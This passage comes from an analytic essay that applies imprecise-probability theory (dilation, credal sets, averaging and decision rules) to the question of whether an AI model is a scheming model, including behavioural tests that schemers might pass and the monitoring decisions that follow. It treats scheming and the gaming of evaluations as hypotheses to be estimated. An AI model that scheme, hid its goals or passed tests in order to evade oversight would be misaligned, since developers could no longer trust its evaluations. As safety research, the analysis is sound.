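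Dilation depends on including the measure that ignores the share, because that measure makes the share and scheming independent. Let λ be the weight on the measure that follows the share. Under a mixture of the two, the probability of a schemer is 0.25 + 0.24λ after the high share and 0.25 − 0.24λ after the low one. If λ has to be at least 0.1, the intervals are 0.274 to 0.49 and 0.01 to 0.226. Neither contains the researchers' initial probability of 0.25, so there is no dilation, though both are wider than that single number. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith that the number of options matters at least somewhat can therefore learn from the count without dilation.

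### A test that might point either way

Now suppose the probability that a model is a schemer is exactly 0.25. Developers run a behavioural test that non-schemers pass with probability 0.9, but how often schemers pass is uncertain.

| Schemers' pass rate | Probability of a schemer after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0 |

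If the set contains every pass rate from 0.3 to 0.8, the probability of a schemer becomes 0.10 to 0.23 after a pass and 0.40 to 0.70 after a failure. The two intervals lie on opposite sides of 0.25, so both results are informative and there is no dilation. If the pass rates run from 0.3 to 1.0, a pass gives 0.10 to 0.27 and a failure gives 0 to 0.70. Both intervals have 0.25 strictly inside them, so the dilation is strict.

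The wider range adds measures on which schemers pass more often than non-schemers. On those measures, a failure is evidence against scheming, because non-schemers fail one time in ten and schemers fail less often. Evaluators in 2026 found that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so it is uncertain whether a given result is evidence for or against scheming.

Dilation can also happen when the starting probability is imprecise. If the probability of scheming ranges from 0.25 to 0.97 before the test, as in the three-measure set, and schemers pass at any rate from 0.3 to 1.0, the interval becomes 0.10 to 0.973 after a pass and 0 to 0.996 after a failure, so it widens whichever result the developers get.

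Data dilate less when every measure agrees on how probable each result is under each hypothesis. Wasserman and Seidenfeld cut the range of an unknown frequency into equal bands. Every measure gives each band the same probability but may spread it within the band in any way. The unknown frequency could be that of schemers under a training recipe, with ten bands of probability 0.1 each. If a perfect test reveals whether one model schemes, only the two middle bands dilate. For example, the probability that the frequency is between 0.4 and 0.5 goes from 0.1 to 0.074–0.109 if the model schemes and to 0.093–0.130 if it doesn't. The effect is small, and it fades as the bands become narrower.

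### White's coin

Roger White turned dilation into an argument against credal sets. Lingamneni (2014), in *A frequentist analysis of White’s Coin Puzzle*, sets it out. You have no idea whether some claim q is true. (Lingamneni's example of such a claim is that Charibert I of France reigned before Chilperic I.) A friend who knows the answer takes a fair coin, writes "q" on one side and "not q" on the other, and puts whichever is true on the heads side. The friend paints over the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands showing "q". Five claims about this seem plausible:

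1. Before the toss, you have no precise credence in q.
2. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 1/2.
3. After the toss, your credence in q equals your credence in heads, because the coin landed heads exactly if q is true.
4. Seeing "q" doesn't change your credence in q.
5. Seeing "q" doesn't change your credence in heads.

They can't all be true, because claims 2 to 5 together imply that your credence in q was 1/2 all along, which contradicts claim 1. White rejects claim 1 and uses the principle of indifference to give q a precise 1/2. Someone with a credal set has to reject claim 5. If a measure in the set gives q probability x, it gives heads probability x after the coin lands on "q". The credence in heads therefore widens from exactly 1/2 to the interval for q.

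Rejecting claim 5 seems strange because you know the coin is fair. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* describes the problem as a conflict between two principles. The first is to match your credence to a known chance, which here is 1/2. The second is to adopt now any opinion you know you will hold after getting more evidence. You know that your credence in heads will be indeterminate whichever side the coin shows, so the second principle seems to require that it be indeterminate already.

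But claim 5 is false for many people who have precise credences. Suppose q is "this AI is a schemer" and you give each of Carlsmith's four classes a probability of 1/4. After the coin lands on "q", your credence in heads is 1/4, because "q" is on the heads side only if q is true. If claims 2 to 5 held for all four classes, each class would have a probability of 1/2 and the total would be 2. So the coin's result is irrelevant to heads only if your credence in q is exactly 1/2, and someone with no view about q has no reason to think their credence is 1/2. It is still strange that their credence in heads becomes less precise, but not that it changes.

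White also raises an objection about betting. Suppose the game is repeated with a new claim each time, and after each toss a seller offers you a bet on heads that costs 1/3 and pays 1. A person who bets only when every measure favours it always declines, although half the tosses land heads. Lingamneni replies that the value of these bets depends on who chooses when to offer them. If the seller offers one after every toss, half of them win and you should take them all. If the seller knows which claims are true and offers a bet only when "q" shows and q is false, every bet loses, and a person who gives each one a 1/2 chance of winning will keep accepting.

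In Lingamneni's view, someone with indeterminate credences can still take the bets when the seller has little room to choose which ones to offer. If the seller holds back only one offer in a hundred, the frequency of heads among the offered bets is within about 0.01 of 1/2. This is a good answer for repeated bets, but it relies on facts about how the bets come to be offered, which the interval doesn't include.

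Giving up credal sets wouldn't remove the phenomenon either. Eva and Stern show that a similar loss of opinion follows from weak rules for comparative confidence. These rules govern judgements of the form "I am at least as confident in this as in that", without using numbers. In the coin example, before the toss you are equally confident in heads and tails, and you have no view on whether q is more likely than not-q. After the coin lands on "q", you know that it landed heads if q is true and tails if q is false. If you still can't compare q with not-q, you can no longer compare heads with tails.

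### Free evidence that costs something

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a person with precise probabilities who maximises expected value never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence before deciding. Let U(a | B) be the expected value of action a after result B. Then

$$\max_a \sum_B p(B)\,U(a \mid B) \;\le\; \sum_B p(B)\,\max_a U(a \mid B).$$

On the left, the person chooses one action now. On the right, they see the result first. They can ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway, so seeing it can't lower the expected value.

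The behavioural test can break this for someone with a set of measures. Suppose that extra monitoring of an AI costs 0.20 and prevents a loss of 1 if the AI is a schemer. Before the test, every measure puts the probability of scheming at 0.25, so monitoring has a net expected gain of 0.05. Suppose the developers monitor only when every measure favours it, which is one possible rule among several. If schemers may pass at any rate from 0.3 to 1.0, the probability could be as low as 0.10 after a pass and 0 after a failure, so the developers would cancel the monitoring whichever result they saw. If they had to see the result before deciding, they would pay up to 0.05 to avoid seeing it. Kadane and colleagues called such a payment "negative tuition", as Stewart and Nielsen report in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*.

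Yet under every measure in the set, looking at the test result is at least as good as not looking. If schemers pass 30% of the time, the developers should monitor only after a failure, and the test raises the expected value from 0.05 to 0.125. If schemers always pass, the developers should monitor only after a pass, and the expected value is 0.065. If the pass rate is 0.9, the test changes nothing and the value stays at 0.05. The loss arises because the best response to the result differs between measures, and the developers' rule is to do nothing when that happens.

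### Ignorance that was there before

In a comment published with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation creates no new uncertainty. We start out knowing little about A and B together, and looking only at the probability of A hides this. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and called dilation a way to diagnose indeterminacy that was already present.

The behavioural test illustrates this. Before the test, the probability that the model is a schemer is exactly 0.25, but the probability that it is a schemer and will pass already ranges from 0.075 to 0.25, because the pass rate for schemers is uncertain. The test changes the question from how likely the model is to be a schemer, which doesn't depend on that rate, to how likely it is given the test result, which does.

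Stewart and Nielsen measure how far apart the members of a set are overall by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two measures give to the same event. They say distention occurs when the greatest distance in the set increases after every possible result, and they prove that dilation and distention can each occur without the other. In the behavioural test, the greatest distance is 0.175 before the result, 0.170 after a pass and 0.70 after a failure. A pass therefore brings the measures slightly closer together, even though it widens the interval for scheming.

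This reply explains where the width comes from, but it doesn't help the developers who cancelled the monitoring, because they lose the 0.05 whether their ignorance is new or has only now become visible.

### Kinds of independence

Pedersen and Wheeler think that much of the alarm about dilation comes from confusing two notions of independence. Two events are stochastically independent if, under every measure in the set, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. One event is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning whether it happened does not change the other's interval. For a single measure the two notions coincide. For a set they can differ, because the probabilities under individual measures may change while the interval stays the same, and because one event can be irrelevant to another without the reverse being true.

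Pedersen and Wheeler apply this to a version of White's puzzle with a fair coin and a mystery coin of unknown bias, in which someone announces whether the two coins matched. White holds that the announcement is irrelevant to the fair coin. James Joyce replies that it is highly relevant, so the credence in heads ought to dilate. Pedersen and Wheeler answer that each is half right, because a consistent set can make the announcement irrelevant to the fair coin even though the two are dependent. They call dilation *improper* when the set leaves out something the person knows about how events are related, such as one being irrelevant to another, and *proper* when the set represents their knowledge correctly. On this account, the dilation in the behavioural test is proper, because nobody knows that a test result is irrelevant to scheming, only that it might count either way.

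The same paper contains a false theorem. According to the theorem, strict dilation occurs exactly when each result counts against A under all the measures that put A near its lowest probability after that result, and in favour of A under all those that put it near its highest. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, confirm that this condition is necessary but show that it isn't sufficient. In their example, two measures give A probabilities of 0.625 and 0.25. After one result these become 0.27 and 0.83, and after the other 0.92 and 0.06. The condition holds for both results, even when all mixtures of the two measures are included, but the first result raises the lower end of the interval from 0.25 to 0.27, so there is no dilation. The proof had confused measures that give A a certain probability with measures that give A that probability after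 the result. The distinction between the two notions of independence still holds, because it doesn't depend on this theorem.

### Other rules for updating

All these intervals come from conditioning every measure in the set. Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare this with two other rules. Dempster's rule finds the upper probability of A after B by dividing the highest probability of "A and B" by the highest probability of B. The geometric rule, which Suppes and Zanotti proposed, finds the lower probability by dividing the lowest by the lowest. Each rule then gets the other end of the interval from the event that A doesn't happen. Applied to the behavioural test with pass rates from 0.3 to 1.0, the rules give:

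| Rule | Schemer, after a pass | Schemer, after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning every measure | 0.10 to 0.27 | 0 to 0.70 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Geometric rule | 0.10 | 0 |

Neither alternative causes dilation, and both give precise probabilities, but each rule's probabilities are incoherent. Under Dempster's rule, the probability that the AI is a schemer rises from 0.25 whether it passes or fails, and under the geometric rule it falls either way. Dempster's rule in effect assumes that schemers always pass if the AI passed, and that they pass only 30% of the time if it failed. The geometric rule swaps these assumptions.

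A person who follows either rule can suffer what Gong and Meng call sure loss. Suppose someone using Dempster's rule sells a contract for 0.25 before the test, and the contract pays 1 if the AI is a schemer. After either test result, they value the contract at 0.27 or more and are willing to buy it back at that price. They then lose at least 0.02, whether or not the AI is a schemer.

Gong and Meng find the same pattern in the three prisoners puzzle. One of three condemned men, chosen at random, will receive parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard says B. Nobody knows how the guard chooses between B and C if A is the one paroled. Conditioning every measure takes A's chance of parole from 1/3 to an interval from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, and the geometric rule gives 0. By symmetry, each rule gives the same answer if the guard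 says C.

A dilated interval can still support a decision. If A could swap fates with C, he should, because under every measure C's chance is at least 1/2 and A's is at most 1/2.

Gong and Meng prove that, for a broad class of sets that includes this one, conditioning every measure never leads to sure loss. But it always gives the widest intervals of the three rules and is the most prone to dilation. Neither it nor the geometric rule can narrow an interval that runs from 0 to 1. Dempster's rule can, but it allows sure loss. Anyone who insists both on avoiding sure loss and on being able to learn from complete ignorance must therefore reject all three. Switching between Dempster's rule and the geometric rule doesn't help either. When an observation has only two possible results and one of these rules dilates an event, the other contracts it, so the interval narrows whatever the result. Gong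 and Meng find contraction just as unsettling as dilation, because it seems to create knowledge out of nothing.

According to Pedersen and Wheeler, Kyburg avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, so he sometimes declines to condition on what he has learned. In the behavioural test, this would leave the probability at 0.25 after either result. Keeping 0.25 is reasonable if the direction of the evidence is completely unknown, but it ignores the possibility that a failure should raise the probability to 0.70.

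Gong and Meng recommend treating dilation as a sign that some structural information is missing from the set, and that more data of the same kind may not supply it. For the behavioural test, the missing information is how often schemers pass compared with non-schemers. Testing many models from the same recipe would provide some of it. If non-schemers pass exactly 90% of the time, an overall pass rate below 90% would mean that schemers pass less often, and the strict dilation would disappear. But a pass rate of 87% would fit a recipe in which 5% of models are schemers that pass 30% of the time just as well as one in which 30% are schemers that pass 80% of the time. Developers would also have to get the 90% figure from models they already knew weren't schemers.

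## Averaging the measures, or acting on an interval

A single probability measure can't dilate, and unless it starts at 0 or 1 it responds to any evidence that bears on the question. Someone who misses these properties in a credal set can recover them by giving each measure $p_i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and averaging:

$$p(\text{schemer}) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(\text{schemer}).$$

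Evidence E changes the weights as well as the measures. The new weight of $p_i$ is proportional to $w_i \times p_i(E)$, so a measure that gave E a relatively low probability loses weight.

The effect can be dramatic. Take the four Beta priors from the case of a hundred models without a schemer. Afterwards, they put the probability that the next model schemes at 0.0098, 0.25, 0.495 and 0.98, and a credal set keeps that whole range. Now give them equal weights at the start. The average is 0.62 before any results. The prior that learns fastest gave a hundred clean models a probability of about 0.01, and none of the others gave it more than about 10⁻¹⁸. After the results, that prior has practically all the weight and the average is 0.0098. (As before, this assumes a perfect test for schemers.)

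*Representing credal imprecision* (Lassiter 2020) defends this arrangement as an alternative to credal sets. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, a person has a single probability distribution that covers the unknown quantities that determine other probabilities, such as a coin's bias. Lassiter compares a football match between two teams known to be evenly matched with one between two unknown teams. Most people would say 50% both times. A hierarchical model can distinguish the two answers, because the distribution over the teams' relative skill is narrow in the first case and wide in the second. That removes one of the main reasons for adopting credal sets. The model also allows people to learn from a starting point of ignorance. Someone who starts with a flat distribution over a coin's bias and sees 150 heads in 300 tosses ends up with about 95% of the weight between 0.44 and 0.56.

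### Two averages of 0.99 and 0.25

With 297 schemer goals and three other goals, counting goals gives a schemer a probability of 0.99, and counting classes gives 0.25. Averaging the two with equal weights gives 0.62.

But one can also average on the log-odds scale, where evidence adds up. The odds of a schemer are 99 under one measure and 1/3 under the other. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of

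$$\sqrt{99 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 5.74,$$

which is a probability of 0.85. The two methods also respond very differently to the number of schemer goals:

| Schemer goals per non-schemer goal (R) | Ordinary average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.620 | 0.852 |
| 9,999 | 0.625 | 0.983 |
| 999,999 | 0.625 | 0.998 |

The ordinary average never exceeds 0.625, however many schemer goals there are. With the log-odds average, the odds grow with the square root of R. This square-root rule would give Carlsmith the formula he lacked for how much the number of restaurants should matter, but nothing in his example shows that it is the right one.

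The case for ordinary averaging is strongest if the measures are rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. For example, training might pick a goal more or less at random, or it might pick a class of model at random and then a goal within it. Probability theory then requires the ordinary average, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, but nobody has good evidence about those probabilities. Experience could improve the weights only if the hypotheses disagreed about something observable, and they disagree about how often training produces schemers, which nobody can yet count.

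If the measures are instead two ways of spreading ignorance, no theorem shows that the ordinary average is better. One attraction of averaging log-odds is that it gives the same result before or after learning evidence that multiplies the odds by the same factor under both measures. Log averaging also preserves independence. In the earlier case of two AIs, the even mixture gave 5/18 for both being schemers, but averaging the logarithms of the joint probabilities and then rescaling gives 1/4, as independence requires. Preserving independence is not always an advantage. If both AIs come from one recipe with an unknown frequency of schemers, finding that one schemes should raise the probability that the other does, as it does with the ordinary average.

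These choices can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 15 and prevents a loss of 20 if the model schemes. It is worth taking when the probability of a schemer is above 15/20, or 0.75. With equal weights, someone who uses the ordinary average declines it, while someone who averages log-odds takes it. Unequal weights can make the ordinary average favor the precaution too, because that average exceeds 0.75 once counting goals has a little over two thirds of the weight. So averaging turns the dispute about which measure is correct into a dispute about the weights and the averaging rule.

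Averaging can also override a preference that everyone shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem of Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish about groups whose members differ in both their probabilities and their values. No single pair of probabilities and values, other than the members' own, is consistent with every preference they all share. For example, suppose two colleagues are considering a precaution that costs 1. One gives scheming a probability of 0.9 but thinks it would do damage of only 1, so the expected loss is 0.9. The other gives it 0.04 and puts the damage at 20, for an expected loss of 0.8. Both decline the precaution. But the average probability is 0.47 and the average damage is 10.5, so the expected loss is about 4.9, and someone acting on the averages would take the precaution.

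### Is some arbitrary choice unavoidable?

A defender of averaging can accept all this and reply that sets need arbitrary choices too. Lassiter stresses that no one can learn without starting assumptions, and a credal set must exclude some priors if it is to allow learning. Carr (2019) argues in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* that sets also depend on an idealisation, and so face the same worry about arbitrariness that was supposed to motivate them. On Carr's view, removing the idealisation turns the imprecise view into a kind of precise view, on which a person is uncertain about what to believe. In the schemer case, that person would have degrees of confidence in counting goals and in counting classes as ways of forming a belief.

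Anthony DiGiovanni replies in *Should you go with your best guess?* (January 2025) that such weights add information the person doesn't have. Each measure represents one way of weighing the considerations, and fixed weights ignore that the person, by assumption, can't say which way is best. The person's intuitions about the weights may also conflict, leaving the weights themselves indeterminate. Equal weights don't solve this, because two methods of forming a probability usually lack the obvious symmetry between heads and tails on a fair coin.

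DiGiovanni also argues that someone who names a number when forced to shows only that they prefer it to other precise answers, not that they prefer it to an indeterminate one. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, adds that hardly anyone thinks the chance of rain is 0.50496847, so the only question is how much imprecision a given case calls for. This doesn't quite follow, because someone can refuse to report eight digits and still think they have a best number that they can't pin down. Levi called this imprecision and distinguished it from indeterminacy.

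The disagreement seems to me to be about whether choosing weights is worse than choosing a boundary. In the schemer example, the choice of boundary matters less. Allowing every weight gives the interval from 0.25 to 0.99 whether one averages the probabilities or the log-odds, whereas equal weights give 0.62 for probabilities and 0.85 for log-odds.

### Refusing a sure gain

An interval may be honest and still lead to bad choices. Elga argues that it does, using two bets on a claim H:

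- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise.

A person knows that someone will offer them bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. They care only about money, and their opinion about H won't change in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is worse whatever happens.

A person with a single probability p never has reason to refuse both, because A has a positive expected value when p is below 0.6 and B has one when p is above 0.4. But if the interval for H runs from 0.10 to 0.80, each bet has a positive expected value on some measures and a negative one on others. If a person may refuse any bet with a negative expected value on some measure, they may refuse A and then refuse B.

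The interval from 0.25 to 0.99 for the probability that a model is a schemer has the same problem. Suppose two research projects cost 10 each, and one returns 25 only if the model schemes, while the other returns 25 only if it doesn't. Developers who assess the projects separately may decline both and give up the certain profit of 5 from funding both.

Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets. One is to have a person bet according to the midpoint of their interval, which is 45% for the interval from 10% to 80%. They would then value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, but if the evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it is hard to see how it could fix an exact price. Another is to say that refusing A narrows the interval so that B becomes attractive. But then putting on a raincoat would have to make a person more confident of rain, even though they had learned nothing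 about the weather. A third is to say that refusing A commits the person to taking B. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money faces the same consequences from B whether or not they refused A, so their history can't matter.

*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) says the midpoint rule is even worse than Elga had thought. Moss found a case in which a person who follows the rule doesn't bet like anyone with precise probabilities. The same can happen with the vacuous set, where each of Carlsmith's four classes has an interval from 0 to 1 and so a midpoint of 0.5. Someone who bets on midpoints would pay up to 0.5 for a ticket on each class, or 2 in total, although exactly one ticket pays out and it pays 1.

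The other correction helps the defenders of sets. Sahlin and Weirich pointed out that the argument fails against a person who chooses the option whose lowest expected value, across all the measures, is highest. Suppose the interval is 0.25 to 0.99. If the person took A, they would also take B, because both together give a certain 5, while A alone has an expected value as low as −9.75. If they refused A, they would also refuse B, whose expected value could be as low as −3.75. They can foresee this, so at the start they are choosing between 5 and 0, and they take A. Elga notes, however, that the rule sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

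Others reject the premise that refusing both bets is irrational. Levi thinks a person need not choose as if the same probability applied in both decisions. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument for the premise. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, maintain that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they also argue that reasoning like Elga's would prove that no two goods are ever incommensurable. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, denies that Elga has established his conclusion.

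Developers can easily avoid the practical harm by drawing up one budget for both projects. They can then compare all four combinations, and funding both is better than funding neither under every measure. Elga's puzzle arises only for someone who knows both decisions are coming and still makes them one at a time.

### The forecasting record

Another argument for single numbers comes from evidence about forecasters. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Replacing the forecasters' numbers with coarser ones that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently reduced accuracy. Vague words can also mislead decision-makers. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance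 of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took as favourable.

Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, applies this lesson to questions about distant consequences. People who answer hard geopolitical questions with precise numbers do better than chance, so Lewis expects a similar process to produce guesses of some value about which actions are best. In the thread under the philosopher William MacAskill's *Ask Me Anything!* (2019), an online question session, a commenter adds that the loss from coarsening accumulates in questions with several parts, because rounding loses some information in each part.

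This is good evidence against reporting a considered 0.43 as "possible", but weaker evidence against credal sets, because a rounded forecast is still a single number, though a less accurate one, whereas a set expresses no preference among the numbers in it. DiGiovanni makes this point and adds that superforecasters, the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments, aren't known to benefit from unlimited decimal places. Their record also comes from questions that were resolved during the tournaments. No one has scored forecasts about scheming, and opinions can also be indeterminate about whether skill at forecasting elections and wars transfers to forecasting the goals of AIs.

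Splitting a question into parts can compound uncertainty as well as information. Suppose that each of Carlsmith's three conditions for scheming (understanding the situation, caring beyond the episode, and expecting reward to serve those concerns) has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, given the ones before it. Their product is between 0.027 and 0.343, so its highest value is almost 13 times its lowest, compared with a little over twice for each condition. Someone skilled at forecasting each part could narrow this range a good deal. Anyone without that skill would be guessing a number for each condition, and the product would be no more reliable than the guesses.

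### A precaution under two intervals

DiGiovanni's proposal for acting on indeterminate beliefs is the maximality rule, on which a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every measure. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares this rule with several others. Four of them cover most of the debate:

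- *Maximality* permits an option unless some single alternative has a higher expected value under every measure.
- *E-admissibility*, which Levi favours, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one measure.
- *Best worst case* (also called Γ-maximin) selects the option with the highest minimum expected value.
- *Best best case* (Γ-maximax) selects the option with the highest maximum expected value.

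Suppose a precaution brings a sure loss of 1 but prevents a loss of 20 if the model schemes. Assume it always works and doesn't affect whether the model schemes. If the probability of scheming is p, taking the precaution has an expected value of −1 and doing nothing has an expected value of −20p, so taking the precaution is better when p is above 0.05.

If the interval for scheming is 0.25 to 0.99, doing nothing has an expected value between −19.8 and −5. The precaution is better under every measure, and all four rules require it. The choice between 0.62 and 0.85 makes no difference here, and neither does Elga's argument, since anyone who insists on a single number from this interval will also take the precaution.

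With R = 99 and k = 10,000, the density-ratio class gives the interval 0.0098 to 0.999999. The expected value of doing nothing now ranges from −0.2 to almost −20, so some measures favor the precaution and others favor doing nothing. Maximality and E-admissibility permit either choice. The best-worst-case rule requires the precaution, because its value of −1 is better than −20, while the best-best-case rule requires doing nothing, because −0.2 is better than −1.

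Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are more. Suppose developers could also buy a partial precaution that costs 0.6 and prevents half of the loss, so that its value is −0.6 − 10p. It beats doing nothing if p is above 0.06 and beats the full precaution if p is below 0.04. Maximality permits it because neither of the other options beats it under every measure, but E-admissibility excludes it because it is not the best of the three under any measure.

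| Rule | Permitted with the interval 0.25 to 0.99 | Permitted with the interval 0.0098 to 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Full precaution | All three options |
| E-admissibility | Full precaution | Full precaution or nothing |
| Best worst case | Full precaution | Full precaution |
| Best best case | Full precaution | Nothing |

Developers could do better than the half-measure by tossing a fair coin between the full precaution and no precaution. The coin toss has an expected value of −0.5 − 10p, which is 0.1 higher than the half-measure's whatever p is. Once they count the coin toss as an option, maximality excludes the half-measure too.

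The best-worst-case rule can also select an option that isn't best under any measure. Troffaes gives an example with six gambles on a coin whose probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The rule selects a gamble that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, but for every probability in the range, at least one of the others has a higher expected value.

Troffaes observes that under maximality and E-admissibility, shrinking the credal set never permits more options. The worst-case and best-case rules don't have this property, and they usually select a single option even under complete ignorance. With the wide interval, someone using the worst-case rule would pay up to 19.99998 for the precaution, nearly the whole loss it might prevent, while someone using the best-case rule would pay no more than about 0.2. Each in effect adopts a single measure from the edge of the set,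 without any reason to think it the most accurate.

Maximality avoids this by leaving the choice open at every price in between, but critics find it too permissive. DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with the question of whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction. Suppose someone has no idea, and then sees the number of signatures on a letter in favour rise from 34,000 to 40,000. That is some evidence for a pause, but too little to settle a question that was indeterminate before. (DiGiovanni isn't confident that beliefs about a pause should be indeterminate.) Similarly, cutting the precaution's price from 1 to 0.9 clearly makes it a better buy, but maximality still permits doing nothing unless the price falls below about 0.2.

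Anyone who buys the precaution at a price of 1 acts as if p were above 0.05, but DiGiovanni replies that a forced choice need not reveal a hidden probability. When expected consequences don't decide the matter, people can choose for other reasons, such as moral constraints on what they may do to others. A developer might buy the precaution because they think it wrong to expose the public to a risk they can't bound, and hold no view about whether the risk is above 5%. This makes the permissiveness tolerable, but the choice then depends on the developer's moral view rather than the credal set.

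### How wide is too wide

An interval settles the choice between the precaution and doing nothing if all of it lies on one side of the break-even probability. Its width matters only indirectly. If the break-even probability is 0.05, the interval from 0.06 to 1 settles the choice, but the much narrower interval from 0.04 to 0.06 doesn't.

For the density-ratio class, the lower probability of a schemer is R/(R + k). If the precaution costs c and prevents a loss of L, every measure favours it when

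$$k < R \times \frac{L - c}{c}.$$

With R = 99 and a loss of 20, the limits are:

| Cost of the precaution | Pays if p is above | Every measure favours it if k is below | Does the interval 0.25 to 0.99 settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1,881 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 396 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.50 | 99 | No |
| 15 | 0.75 | 33 | No |

When k is at its limit for the least burdensome precaution, the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.999995. The decision can therefore be clear even when we are almost completely uncertain about scheming, provided that the precaution's burden is small compared with the loss. If the precaution works only half the time, the break-even probability doubles to 0.10 and the limit on k falls to 891.

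The limit is proportional to R, so the count of schemer goals still affects the decision even when it can't fix a probability. Lowering the cost of the precaution makes little difference in Carlsmith's example, which has 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for each non-schemer goal. At a cost of 1, every measure favours the precaution if the selection against schemers is at most about 104 bits, compared with 100 bits at a cost of 10. If developers know only that the selection is between 90 and 110 bits, they can't settle whether to take the precaution even at a cost of 1. If they can narrow the range to between 98 and 102 bits, they should take it at that cost, although the probability of scheming could still be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.
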